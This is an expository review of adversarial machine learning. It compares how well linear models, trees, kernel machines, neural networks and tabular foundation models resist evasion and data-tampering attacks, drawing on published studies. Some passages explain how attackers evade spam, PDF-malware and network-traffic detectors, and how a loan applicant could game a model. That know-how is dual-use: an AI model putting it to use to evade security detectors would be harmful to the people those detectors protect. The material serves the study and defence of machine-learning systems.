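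Spammers evaded linear filters by misspelling words that the filter associated with spam and adding words common in ordinary email. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces adversarial machine learning to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed by Lowd and Meek, studied attacks on these filters, though many researchers date the field to 2014. *Visual Spoofing in content based spam detection* (2020) recounts that Dalvi and colleagues assumed the attacker knew the filter perfectly. Lowd and Meek replied that a real spammer would first have to learn enough about the filter by probing it.

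The table's last row applies to a spammer who wants to add as few words as possible, and who should therefore start with the word that has the most favourable weight. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) reports the effect of one such word on a naive Bayes filter, which adds up the evidence from each word separately. Adding one good word to each spam message cut the filter's accuracy from 88.6% to 76.1% and raised the share of spam it missed from 19% to 50%, though the latter figure varied widely between repetitions.

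### Decision trees

A decision tree divides the space of possible applicants into boxes, one for each leaf. Everyone inside a box gets the same answer, so the attacker needs to find the nearest box with a different one. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, turn this into an exact calculation. For each fact t, a leaf's box runs from a lower limit lₜ to an upper limit rₜ. The gap is zero if the applicant's value xₜ is already between them, xₜ − rₜ if it is too high, and lₜ − xₜ if it is too low. The ℓ∞ distance to the leaf is the largest of these gaps, and the smallest successful attack is

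r* = min over leaves with another answer of (max over facts t of gapₜ).

Suppose a tree approves applicants only if x₁, a measure of income, is above 0.50 and x₂, a measure of debt, is at most 0.40. It refuses an applicant at (0.45, 0.30), who meets the debt condition but is 0.05 short on income. Raising stated income by just over 0.05 is enough to change the decision. If the applicant's debt were 0.47, they would also have to lower stated debt by 0.07, and the ℓ∞ distance to the approval box would be 0.07, the larger of the two gaps.

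Thousands of tiny changes don't add up in a single tree as they do in a linear model. A six-level tree applies at most six tests on the way to any leaf, so an attacker never has to alter more than six features, even if there are 10,000 to choose from. But a tree can be very fragile near a threshold. An applicant with an income of 0.95 and a debt of exactly 0.40 is approved, but the slightest increase in debt leads to a refusal, and the high income does nothing to offset it.

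The standard attacks on networks use the gradient, which lists how fast the score changes as each input changes. A tree's output is flat inside each box and jumps at the edges, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and the attacker can't use it to choose a direction. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, used the tree's structure instead. Their attack starts at the applicant's leaf, climbs to the nearest branching point that also leads to a different answer, and changes whatever facts are needed to reach that answer. It's quick, but it can miss the smallest change, because the nearest leaf in the tree need not be the nearest box. For example, the threshold that an applicant almost crosses may be at the top of the tree, which the attack reaches last.

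Checking every leaf's box avoids this problem and is fast for one tree. In an ensemble, the attacker has to find a combination of leaves, one from each tree, whose boxes overlap and whose outputs add up to the wrong answer. In 2016 Kantchelian and colleagues wrote this search as an optimisation problem that standard software can solve exactly, though large ensembles can take a very long time.

### Following the slope

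Kernel machines with a smooth measure of similarity do have a useful gradient. With the Gaussian kernel K(x, xᵢ) = exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), where γ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance, the gradient of the score is

∇f(x) = 2γ Σ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ)(xᵢ − x).

Each term points from the applicant towards a past borrower if that borrower's weight αᵢ is positive, and away if it is negative. Similar borrowers affect the gradient more. An applicant who follows the gradient therefore becomes more like nearby borrowers whose records raise the score.

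In the loan network, some of the 128 middle units output zero for a given applicant and the others are active. As long as the same units stay active, the network is a weighted sum of the ten facts, and the gradient is the list of weights in that sum. Software computes the gradient by working backwards through the layers, as it does in training, except that the attacker needs to know how the error changes with the input rather than with the network's trained weights.

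The simplest gradient attack takes one step. Goodfellow and colleagues called theirs the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

Here θ is the model's parameters, y is the right label, and J is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker shifts every input by ε in whichever direction increases the loss. This is exactly the best ℓ∞ attack on a logistic regression, because its slopes are the same everywhere, but only an approximation for a network, because its slopes can change as the inputs shift.

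Suppose the network's score rises by 5 for each unit of stated income, and the applicant may raise stated income by up to 0.04. At that slope, the full increase would raise the score by 0.2. But after an increase of 0.01, a middle unit switches off, and the score then falls by 3 per unit. The full step therefore gains 0.05 and then loses 0.09, leaving the applicant worse off. An iterated attack avoids this by taking small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. If a step takes the input outside the permitted range, the attack moves it back to the nearest permitted point, which is called projection.

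The iterated form came first. Biggio, Corona and colleagues applied it to detectors of malicious PDF files in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first presented in 2013). The detectors counted occurrences of about 100 keywords in each file's internal structure. Deleting keywords could break the file, so the attacker could only add them. The researchers attacked neural networks and support vector machines, which are trained to leave the widest possible gap between two classes. A support vector machine can be linear or use a kernel.

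Adding five to ten keywords was nearly always enough to get past the linear detector. The attack repeatedly added the keyword with the most helpful weight, usually "/Linearized", until it reached the cap of 100, then moved on to the next. The Gaussian kernel machine was somewhat harder to fool, and the networks seemed much harder. But the networks' scores were almost flat for many malicious files, so the gradient was close to zero and the attack stopped.

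Biggio and colleagues then added a second term to the attack, which pulled each file towards known harmless ones. The attack could then cross the flat regions, and it fooled the networks far more often. The extra term only made the attack on the linear detector less direct, because that detector already had a clear slope everywhere. The flat score had made the networks look safer than they were. Defensive distillation, a training method that had defeated earlier attacks, also made networks look safer than they were. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) introduced stronger attacks and found that the method gave little protection.

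Also in 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), approached the problem from the other end. Instead of fixing a budget, they looked for the smallest change r that would make a network give an image x a chosen wrong label l. They minimised

c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l),

while keeping every pixel within its valid range. The constant c sets how much the size of the change counts against getting the wrong label, and they searched for a value that produced the label with as little change as possible. They found an adversarial example for every image they tried. With AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, they turned randomly chosen photographs into "ostriches" with an average pixel change of 0.0065, less than two of the 255 steps of brightness.

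In one comparison, random noise strong enough to make handwritten digits barely readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while targeted changes roughly a sixteenth as large left none correctly classified. A network that passes a test with heavy random noise can therefore still fail against a very small targeted change.

### Using only the model's answers

Attackers often can't see inside the model. If it returns a probability, they can estimate how that probability changes with each input by nudging the input up, then down, and comparing the two results. This takes two queries per input, so 20 for a loan application with 10 inputs and 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 photograph, and an iterated attack repeats them at every step. Practical attacks use fewer queries by changing random combinations of inputs at once.

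An attacker can change a decision even if the model returns only "approved" or "refused". Cheng and colleagues published a method in 2019 that works on trees as well as networks. The attacker picks a direction, such as "more income and slightly less debt", and finds how far the input must move that way before the answer changes. This search is quick because each step halves the interval containing the boundary, so ten steps narrow it to about a thousandth of its original length. The attacker then tilts the direction slightly and measures again, keeping the changes that bring the boundary closer.

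This works on trees because the distance to the boundary usually changes smoothly as the direction changes, even though the tree's answer jumps. In *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) used the method to fool boosted ensembles of 200 trees with changes to images of digits and clothing that looked like faint noise. On models small enough for the exact search, the method found changes similar in size to those from the exact search in much less time. The lack of a gradient makes trees less convenient to attack but gives them little protection.

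### Attacks that carry over to other models

An attacker can also build a substitute model, find an input that fools it, and try that input on the real model. This often works, even when the two models belong to different families. Researchers call this transfer.

An attack on one linear model can also work on another if their weights are similar. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), two logistic regressions trained on different samples of 3s and 7s learned similar weights, so shifting each pixel according to one model's weights also pushes the other model's score the wrong way.

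Papernot and colleagues measured transfer on MNIST digits. They trained five models of each type on separate sets of 10,000 images. Adversarial examples transferred between logistic regressions more than 94% of the time and between deep networks at least 49% of the time. The researchers then measured transfer between different types, using one model of each type trained on the full set of 50,000 images. Attacks made for the logistic regression fooled the support vector machine 91% of the time and the decision tree 87% of the time.

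The decision tree was the easiest model to fool in this comparison, with error rates from 47% to 89% depending on which model the attack was made for. The deep network was the hardest, with error rates from 1% to 38%. A vote among all five models got up to 44% of the altered digits wrong. A slightly larger attack designed for a particular network fooled it almost every time, so the deep network's low error rates don't show that it could resist an attacker who knew its weights. The comparison is also uneven because the attack on the tree made changes about a tenth as large as the other attacks did, which helps explain why so few of its examples fooled the network.

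A substitute is more useful if it imitates the target closely. Papernot and colleagues started with 100 images of digits and used the target model to label them. They trained a substitute on the labeled images, then created new ones by altering each image in a direction that would change the substitute's output, and had the target label those too. Each round doubled the number of images, so three rounds took 800 queries in total.

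They tried this on models they had trained through Amazon's and Google's online services, without using knowledge of how the services worked. Each model classified about 92% of unaltered digits correctly. The researchers fooled Amazon's model on 96% of inputs and Google's on 89% with a logistic regression as the substitute and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. The rates were 87% and 85% with a deep network as the substitute and the same number of queries. They later found in Amazon's documentation that its service also used logistic regression, which probably explains why the simpler substitute worked so well.

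Keeping a model secret is therefore a weak defence, although it makes an attack harder. Sending 800 applications to a lender would attract attention, but an attacker who can get similar records needs fewer queries. Biggio and colleagues trained substitutes on just 100 PDF files labelled by the target, and their attacks worked almost as well as when they knew the whole model.

### Why adversarial examples exist

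Szegedy and colleagues suspected that adversarial examples arise from the complexity of networks. They pictured these examples as rare pockets, scattered among normal inputs and hard to find by chance. Goodfellow and colleagues instead argued that networks are fragile because they behave too much like linear models. Designers build networks from mostly linear parts because these are easier to train, but small changes to many inputs then add up, as they do in logistic regression.

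To support this, Goodfellow and colleagues ran their one-step attack on several models trained on MNIST, again with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25. Confidence here means the probability a model assigns to its answer.

| Model | Error under attack | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, ten digits | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Deep network | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Radial-basis network | 55.4% | 1.2% |

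A radial-basis network resembles a Gaussian kernel machine. Its score is high only near certain learned centres and fades as an input moves away, instead of continuing to rise. It still got more than half of the altered digits wrong, but its confidence in those answers was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. A system that passed low-confidence cases to a person would have caught most of the mistakes. However, the network was worse at recognising new digits that were not close to a centre. A one-step attack is also weak against a curved score, so a stronger attack might have worked better.

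The linear account also explains transfer, in which an attack made for one model fools another. If different models all resemble the linear model that fits the same data, they should make similar mistakes. When a deep network and a linear model both got an altered digit wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The deep network and a radial-basis network did so 54.3% of the time. Averaging the outputs of several networks gave little protection. Twelve networks, each trained from a different random start, together got 91.1% of digits wrong when the attack targeted the whole group.

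The strict form of the linear account is wrong about networks. A network's score is made of many flat pieces joined at angles, and under that account an image and its altered version would lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that they lie on different pieces, and that the line between them crossed more bends than a line in a random direction. A looser version of the account could still hold, because the one-step attack can succeed if the slopes stay broadly similar from piece to piece.

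Tanay and Griffin raised a different objection in 2016. Adding inputs can increase the margin as well as the damage an attacker can do, so a model with more inputs is not always more fragile. The calculation with 10,000 inputs kept the margin at 1, which makes sense only if each input carries very little information. This suggests another explanation, based more on the data than on the model.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that models are fragile because they learn patterns that predict the right answer but are easy to alter. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let f(x) measure some pattern in the input, scaled to average zero. The pattern is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if that average stays above zero after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every input. A useful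 pattern that fails this test is a non-robust feature. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not penalize a model for using such features.

The 10,000-input model can be built entirely from weak inputs, and relying on many of them makes it fragile. Suppose each input averages 0.01 for one class and −0.01 for the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5. One input alone identifies the class 50.8% of the time. If the inputs vary independently, the equally weighted sum of all 10,000 is right 97.7% of the time. But if an attacker shifts every input by 0.02 towards the wrong class, the model is right only 2.3% of the time. With four inputs averaging 0.5 and −0.5, the same attack would barely reduce accuracy.

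To look for such features in real pictures, Ilyas and colleagues altered each CIFAR-10 training photograph slightly so that an existing network would assign it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled it with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog to a person might now be labelled "cat". A new network trained on these pictures got 63.3% of ordinary, correctly labelled photographs right, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data and 10% for guessing. The alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of the assigned classes.

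Traces of visible shapes, such as ears, might have leaked into the alterations and helped the network. In a second version, the researchers gave every picture from one class the same wrong label, such as labeling all the dogs as cats. Learning the visible shapes would therefore have lowered the network's test score, but the new network still classified 43.7% of the test pictures correctly.

This also helps explain why attacks transfer between models, since two models trained on similar data are likely to learn the same fragile patterns. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures, the designs that learned the most from them were also fooled most often by attacks made for the original network.

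The feature account doesn't cover every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran constructed some that contain no useful pattern, and a network trained on those does not learn to classify ordinary pictures. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights. The line between the two kinds of feature is also not always clear. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) finds that some fragile patterns, though they look meaningless on their own, are closely tied to the visible shapes that people use.

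Both accounts also apply to conventional models. The linear one applies most exactly to logistic regression, and a tree can also split on a fragile feature. The lender's data may well contain such a feature, such as an applicant's bank balance on the day before applying. That balance can predict repayment well among people who aren't trying to influence the model, but it is also one of the easiest facts to change.

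## Which kind withstands attack better in experiments

Experiments conflict on the rule of thumb that a network is easier to fool than a conventional model under the same attack budget. Some kernel machines withstand attack better than networks on small images, but linear models do worse than networks on similar images. In one comparison on tabular data, the most robust and the least robust models were both networks. The results conflict partly because "conventional model" covers very different kinds of model, and partly because a weak attack can make a model seem robust.

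### Kernel machines against networks on small pictures

Yadav and colleagues compared kernel machines and neural networks under attack, mostly on three collections of small greyscale pictures. The collections show clothing (FashionMNIST), handwritten digits (QMNIST) and characters from old Japanese texts (KMNIST), and each has ten classes. On each collection, the researchers trained several kernel machines, fully connected networks like the loan network, and LeNet, a small convolutional network. A convolutional network looks for the same small patterns in every part of a picture. The attacker could see inside every model. The researchers ran two iterated gradient attacks, one with a fixed step size and one that adjusts its step size as it goes, and recorded the lower of the two accuracies.

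The most striking result comes from KMNIST under attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 40/255, five times the typical budget for image classifiers. A Gaussian kernel machine trained with the same loss as logistic regression got 73.4% of the characters right. LeNet got 28.0% right and a fully connected network got 20.1%, even though both had adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked versions of its own training examples.

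Smaller budgets give a different ranking. The table shows KMNIST results for models without adversarial training. WideResNet is a convolutional network far larger than LeNet. The Laplacian kernel resembles the Gaussian kernel, but its similarity depends on the distance between two pictures rather than the squared distance.

| Model | No attack | 8/255 | 20/255 | 40/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 98.6% | 95.0% | 30.7% | 0.1% |
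| LeNet | 95.5% | 87.3% | 57.6% | 4.1% |
| Laplacian kernel, squared loss | 92.6% | 86.7% | 69.5% | 13.5% |
| Laplacian kernel, logistic loss | 92.3% | 85.1% | 62.6% | 12.5% |
| Gaussian support vector machine | 93.1% | 83.0% | 49.5% | 3.9% |

At an attack budget of 8/255, WideResNet is the most robust model in the table by nearly eight points. At 20/255 it is the least robust, and a Laplacian kernel machine is the most robust. At 40/255 every model is close to or below the 10% accuracy expected from guessing. The Laplacian machines lose accuracy more gradually than the networks, but on these characters that helps them only when the budget is fairly large.

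On clothing images, kernel machines are well ahead at 8/255. The Gaussian machine with the logistic loss keeps 72.3% accuracy, compared with 26.9% for LeNet and 0.02% for WideResNet. The same budget lowered WideResNet's accuracy by less than four points on Japanese characters. One likely reason it does more damage on clothing is that a shirt may differ from a coat only in faint shading, while ink differs from paper by most of the brightness scale, so a shift of eight steps hides more of the difference between classes.

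The Gaussian kernel alone can't explain the 73.4% figure, because two other machines with that kernel, trained with different losses, kept no more than 16.2% at the same budget. The comparison with LeNet is also uneven. The researchers trained the KMNIST networks to resist changes of up to 16/255 but tested them at 40/255, and networks trained for the larger budget might have kept more. The kernel machine, however, had no adversarial training.

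Kernel logistic regression with a Gaussian kernel was less accurate on unaltered pictures, but that doesn't account for all of its advantage in robustness. On clothing, it got 87.0% of unaltered pictures right, compared with 90.5% for LeNet and 93.6% for WideResNet. A model can be robust because it has learned less, since one that ignores its input is perfectly robust. To check for this, Yadav and colleagues took 388 clothing pictures that every model classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would fool each model. The median picture needed a larger change to fool kernel logistic regression than to fool either adversarially trained network. On KMNIST, it needed nearly twice as large a change.

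### Why some kernel machines are fragile

Earlier work was less favourable to kernel machines. Yadav and colleagues cite a 2021 MIT thesis by Wang, which found support vector machines with linear and Gaussian kernels fragile, and Han and Rubinstein, who found in 2017 that Gaussian support vector machines became much harder to attack when the kernel was made less smooth. Yadav and colleagues say that Gaussian machines are robust if properly tuned. Their table supports this only in part, since the Gaussian support vector machine does worse than LeNet on KMNIST at 8/255, 20/255 and 40/255, though better on clothing.

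The most important setting is the length scale, which determines how quickly similarity fades with distance. With the Laplacian kernel, a shorter length scale generally made the model more robust to large changes but could lower its clean accuracy. With the Gaussian kernel, the effect varied between datasets. Two studies of Gaussian kernel machines can therefore reach different conclusions without either being wrong.

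Learning features also matters. An ordinary kernel machine gives every input equal importance when it measures similarity. A recursive feature machine learns which inputs, or combinations of inputs, should count for more. It replaces K(x, z) with

K(√M x, √M z), where M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ.

Here f is the current model, the sum runs over the n training examples, and M is large in directions where the score changes quickly. The procedure trains a kernel machine, computes M, stretches the inputs along those directions and trains again.

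Learning features raised a Gaussian kernel machine's clean accuracy on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, from 62.6% to 82.5%. That advantage had almost disappeared at an attack budget of 2/255, and at 8/255 the machine with learned features was only 21.3% accurate, against 34.4% for the plain one. This is roughly what one would expect, because stretching the inputs along a direction makes a small change in that direction count for more, which helps an attacker as well as the model. The result suggests that the plain machine is robust partly because it doesn't learn features, which is also why it is less accurate on hard pictures.

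Yadav and colleagues tested only five two-class problems from CIFAR-10, such as telling aeroplanes from frogs. Networks have their largest lead in accuracy on this dataset of colour photographs. Kernel machines retained up to four points more accuracy than fully connected networks in four of the five problems. LeNet did about as well as the kernel machines under ℓ2 attacks and better under ℓ∞ attacks. The kernel machines' large advantages on clothing and Japanese characters didn't carry over, even to this simplified version of a harder task.

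### When the gradient misleads the attacker

A high robust accuracy can mean that no successful change to the input exists, or that the attack failed to find one. Attacks often fail this way because of gradient masking, where the slope of the score is too flat or too erratic to guide the attacker towards a mistake. In an early case, flat scores protected the PDF detectors from the first version of Biggio and colleagues' attack.

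Yadav and colleagues found a clear example among their conventional models. A random feature classifier approximates a kernel machine, but instead of comparing each input with every training example, it passes the input through thousands of randomly chosen wave functions and takes a weighted sum of the results. For the Laplacian kernel, some of these waves have very high frequencies, so the score rises and falls rapidly as the input changes. An attacker can therefore learn little from the slope at one point about how the score will change farther away.

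To detect this, the researchers also ran an attack that never asks for the gradient. It draws a random list Δ of +1s and −1s, one for each pixel, nudges the whole picture a small distance α along Δ and then the same distance the other way, and estimates the gradient as

[L(x + αΔ) − L(x − αΔ)] / 2α × Δ,

where L is the loss. Averaging over 16 or 32 random lists gives a rough direction for the next step. This attack has less information than one that can see the exact gradient, so it should normally do worse. If it does better, the gradient was misleading.

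On KMNIST at 8/255, a Laplacian random feature classifier kept 84.6% accuracy under the gradient attack and 30.1% under the rougher attack. At 40/255, its accuracy was 71.2% under the gradient attack and 8.1% under the rougher one. If tested with only the gradient attack, it would have looked almost as robust as the Gaussian machine that kept 73.4%.

The Gaussian machine itself passed the test. On clothing at 8/255, it scored 78.5% under the rougher attack and 72.3% under the gradient attack. The researchers report no sign of masking in it on any of the three main collections, but they give figures only for clothing and digits, not for KMNIST, where its lead is most surprising. The rougher attack moves pixels by at most 0.001 when it estimates the slope, so a nearly flat score could stall it too. An attack that uses only the model's final answers, or one carried over from another model, would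 be a useful further test.

Gradient masking can also make networks look more robust than they are. In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, widening a convolutional network helped it withstand gradient attacks, and its gradients shrank as it widened. But wider networks did no better against the stronger attack that had earlier defeated defensive distillation, so a test with gradient attacks alone would have suggested that larger networks are safer.

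### Linear models against networks

The same 2019 study compared a small convolutional network with logistic regression and a linear support vector machine under four kinds of attack, using MNIST digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs. The network withstood every attack better than both linear models on all three datasets.

This need not contradict the results for kernel machines. A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so the effects of small changes keep adding up for as long as the attacker continues. A Gaussian kernel machine's score fades as the input moves away from the training examples. On small pictures, good kernel machines may well be harder to attack than convolutional networks, and convolutional networks harder than linear models.

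The comparison is harder to interpret because the researchers tested only the pictures that each model had first classified correctly, and reported the share that stayed correct. Suppose a network gets 900 of the lender's 1,000 test applications right, and 700 of them stay right under attack. A logistic regression gets 800 right, and 660 stay right. The network has the higher robust accuracy, 70% to 66%, but the logistic regression keeps a larger share of its correct decisions, 82.5% to 77.8%. The lender needs robust accuracy to know how many decisions will be correct during an attack, and the share that stays correct to know how often an attack turns a correct decision into a mistake.

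The researchers chose their measure to remove the effect of clean accuracy but acknowledge that some of the effect remains. The linear models were much less accurate than the network on house numbers and CIFAR-10. A model that struggles with a task may classify many pictures correctly by only a small margin, so an attack can easily change its answers on them.

Their other experiments suggest two more reasons why studies disagree. Networks became more fragile as the number of classes grew, so results from two-class tests, where Yadav and colleagues found their largest gaps, may not carry over to ten-class ones. In one of those tests, with two types of clothing at 20/255, a kernel machine kept 70 points more than a fully connected network. As the amount of training data increased, networks first became easier to attack and then harder, and the turning point came later for more complex pictures.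 A comparison of two kinds of model on one dataset could therefore come out differently with ten times as much data.

### Detecting malicious traffic

Logistic regression seems to withstand attack better than neural networks on security data. Zhang, Liu and Dong (2024), in *CARE*, trained detectors to recognise malicious network traffic from 80 measurements of each connection. Their attacks altered only the measurements that an attacker could control and recalculated any that depended on those. Several gradient attacks succeeded 6.2% of the time against logistic regression and more than 90% against neural networks. The researchers concluded that logistic regression was the most robust model, and that trees could be even more vulnerable than neural networks because attacks using only the model's answers fooled them so easily.

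The 6.2% figure applies to only four of the six gradient attacks. The other two succeeded 98.4% of the time. The difference is mostly due to the limit on how much each attack could change the measurements. Eight of the twelve basic attacks could change every measurement by up to 0.05, while the other four could make a total change of up to 1, divided among the measurements in any way. The table shows the most successful attack of each type.

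| Detector | Each measurement may change by 0.05 | Total change may reach 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| Convolutional network | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| Logistic regression | 6.2% | 98.4% |
| Support vector machine | 97.9% | 99.7% |
| Decision tree | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Random forest | 37.7% | 97.9% |
| XGBoost | 79.8% | 97.7% |

These figures are the attacker's success rates, so lower is better for the defender. With a total budget of 1, the attacker beats every detector almost every time, so the detectors can't be usefully ranked. With a budget of 0.05 per measurement, logistic regression withstands attack far better than the other detectors.

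The formula for attacking a linear model explains the contrast. Small changes to every measurement can move the score by 0.05 times the sum of the absolute weights, while concentrating the whole allowed change on one measurement can move it by the largest absolute weight. Logistic regression mostly withstood the small changes but not the concentrated one, so its largest usable weight must be more than a twentieth of the sum. This means the detector relies heavily on a few measurements, and an attacker who can freely alter one of them will evade it without changing the other 79.

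The random forest's 37.7% is less reliable than logistic regression's 6.2%. A one-step gradient attack is close to the best possible attack on a linear model, so a better method probably wouldn't succeed much more often. But the attacks on the forest under that budget tried to estimate a slope, and a forest's score is flat nearly everywhere. HopSkipJump, which needs only the model's final answers, beat the forest 97.9% of the time, but the researchers tested it only under the other budget. It isn't clear how much of the forest's apparent strength comes from the budget and how much from the choice of attack.

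Testing with only one attack can make a model seem much more robust than it is. One attack on the support vector machine succeeded 1.6% of the time, while three others with the same budget succeeded 97.9% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues also attacked MalConv, a convolutional network that detects malware from a program's raw bytes. The altered file still had to run and do harm. The best attack cut the detection rate from 84.5% to 29.5%. This shows that the network is vulnerable to realistic changes, but the researchers did not test a conventional detector in the same way. Biggio and colleagues' earlier work on PDF malware did compare the two kinds, and its linear detector was easier to evade than its kernel machine.

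### Credit, phishing and hospital tables

An attacker who alters a row in a table has to keep it believable. A loan whose monthly payment doesn't fit its amount, interest rate and term would fail a basic check before it reached the model. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) builds such rules into attacks on three datasets of credit applications (28 columns, 9 rules), web addresses (63 columns, 14 rules) and intensive-care records (186 columns, 31 rules).

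The attack has two stages. The first follows the gradient, but subtracts a penalty for each broken rule and repairs the row after every step. The second is an evolutionary search, which tries many altered rows and keeps those that come closest to fooling the model while breaking few rules and staying near the original. The search needs only the model's outputs, so it also works on tree-based models.

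The table gives accuracy before and after the full attack for six of the nine models. The researchers measured accuracy only on the positive class in each dataset, such as phishing addresses, so a model's figure before the attack is not its overall accuracy. TabICL is a tabular foundation model like TabPFN. STG and TabNet are neural networks trained on each dataset.

| Model | Credit | Phishing | Intensive care |
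|---|---|---|---|
| STG | 66.0% → 52.6% | 93.3% → 56.9% | 77.6% → 63.6% |
| TabNet | 67.5% → 0.3% | 93.4% → 9.1% | 79.7% → 5.5% |
| TabPFN, second version | 59.7% → 9.0% | 97.1% → 25.2% | 70.7% → 30.8% |
| TabICL | 59.6% → 10.2% | 96.7% → 20.2% | 75.5% → 30.5% |
| Random forest | 64.6% → 27.5% | 95.9% → 48.3% | 49.3% → 11.0% |
| XGBoost | 67.9% → 10.3% | 97.4% → 16.3% | 80.4% → 35.7% |

The gap between STG and TabNet, both networks, is larger than any gap between networks and trees. STG learns to ignore columns it doesn't need, which may help by leaving attackers fewer to exploit. The pretrained networks perform similarly to XGBoost, with about equal results on credit, better results on phishing and worse results on intensive care. Based on these results, a lender that switched from boosted trees to the 2025 TabPFN for its accuracy would have no clear reason to expect more or less trouble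 from attackers.

Trees face only the search stage of this attack, because the gradient stage can't run on them. One stage alone can be much weaker than both. On phishing, TabICL's accuracy was 82.9% after the gradient stage alone and 20.2% once the search was added. The search behind the table's figures ran for 100 rounds and was not exhaustive. Raising the number of rounds from 50 to 200 more than halved the accuracy of both pretrained networks on phishing.

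The random forest's 27.5% on credit is too high. Djilani and colleagues took altered applications designed to fool one model and tried them on the others. Those designed to fool VIME, another of the networks, left the forest with 6.5%, so the search aimed directly at the forest had missed most of the changes that would fool it. The same applications left TabPFN with 9.9%, almost as low as a direct attack did, so an attacker could fool it nearly as often without access to it. STG's lead on credit looks more reliable. No applications designed for another model took it below 59.8%, so the direct attack remained the strongest.

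The budget also limits what the credit results can show. Halving or doubling it made little difference to the pretrained networks there, which suggests that the attacks had already done nearly all the damage they could. The table shows which models broke under a generous budget, but not which would need the larger change before approving a bad loan, and a lender may most want to know that.

Yadav and colleagues also compared a fully connected network with two kernel machines on tabular data, using a different attack that infers the rules from the data. No model did best on every dataset. At the largest attack budget, the plain kernel machine kept 85.9% on bank marketing records, while the network kept 64.6%. On census records used to predict income, the network kept 60.0% and the plain kernel machine 40.0%. On phishing sites, these two were about equal, and the kernel machine with learned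 features did best, with 41.8%.

The researchers calculated those figures using only the altered rows that obeyed the rules at each stage of the attack, so the set of rows changed between stages. At the smallest budget, the network's accuracy on the bank's records appeared to rise from 87.8% to 90.3% after the attack's main stage because the dropped rows were harder for it, on average, than the ones kept. A fairer count would start from a fixed set of rows and treat each failed attack as a success for the model.

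### Tampering with the old records

All of these attacks alter the new input. A tabular foundation model also uses the old labelled records each time it makes a prediction, so an attacker who can tamper with those records has another way to attack it. Biloš and colleagues designed attacks around the way each network uses its records. The 2025 TabPFN takes a weighted vote in which a handful of records carry most of the weight, so one attack flips their labels.

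TabICL's second version instead acts as if it averages the records in each class into one typical case and then chooses the class whose typical case is nearest. The researchers targeted it with a distortion that disrupts the distances between values. Both attacks caused the failures the researchers had predicted, and affected the pretrained networks differently from baseline models refitted to the data. A difference is expected for trees because, if a distortion keeps the values in the same order, a refitted tree can move its thresholds and sort the training records exactly as before.

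A loan applicant normally can't edit the lender's files, but may be able to add to them by taking out several small loans and repaying them on time, which creates real records labeled "repaid". If a later application for a much larger loan resembles those records closely enough, a model that relies on a few similar cases could give those records a lot of weight. Checking that each new application is valid would not catch this, because every record is genuine.

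## What it costs to make each kind robust

Researchers trained most of the models in those experiments for accuracy alone. A defender can instead train a model on the worst inputs an attacker could produce. This takes little computation for linear models, more for trees and a great deal for large networks, and it often lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs.

### Linear models

Label a past loan y = +1 if the borrower repaid and y = −1 if not. A linear support vector machine trains with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)), which is zero when the model is right by a margin of at least 1 and grows steadily as the margin shrinks. If the attacker may shift every fact by up to ε, the worst shift lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The loss only grows as the margin falls, so the worst-case loss is

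max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖₁).

If the weights add up to 6 and the budget is 0.05, the extra term is 0.3. An application with a margin of 1.1 then has no loss when unaltered and a loss of 0.2 under attack. Robust training minimises the average of this formula over the lender's records, without having to search for an attack.

The extra term penalises large weights, a technique called regularisation that statisticians already use to stop a model from fitting noise. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2024) shows that training against an ℓ∞ attacker resembles Lasso, which sets many weights to zero, while training against an ℓ2 attacker resembles ridge regression, which shrinks all of them. The training problem is also convex, so the software cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best solution.

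The resemblance isn't exact, because lasso adds its penalty to the total loss, where it always counts, while the robust formula puts it inside the maximum, where it stops counting for any example the model gets right by a wide enough margin. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that the penalty fades in the same way in logistic regression, and concluded that an ordinary weight penalty is more pessimistic than the robust one. When they applied an ordinary weight penalty to the first layer of a digit-recognising network, even a coefficient of 0.0025 was too strong for the network to fit its training data, although adversarial training with a budget of 0.25 worked well.

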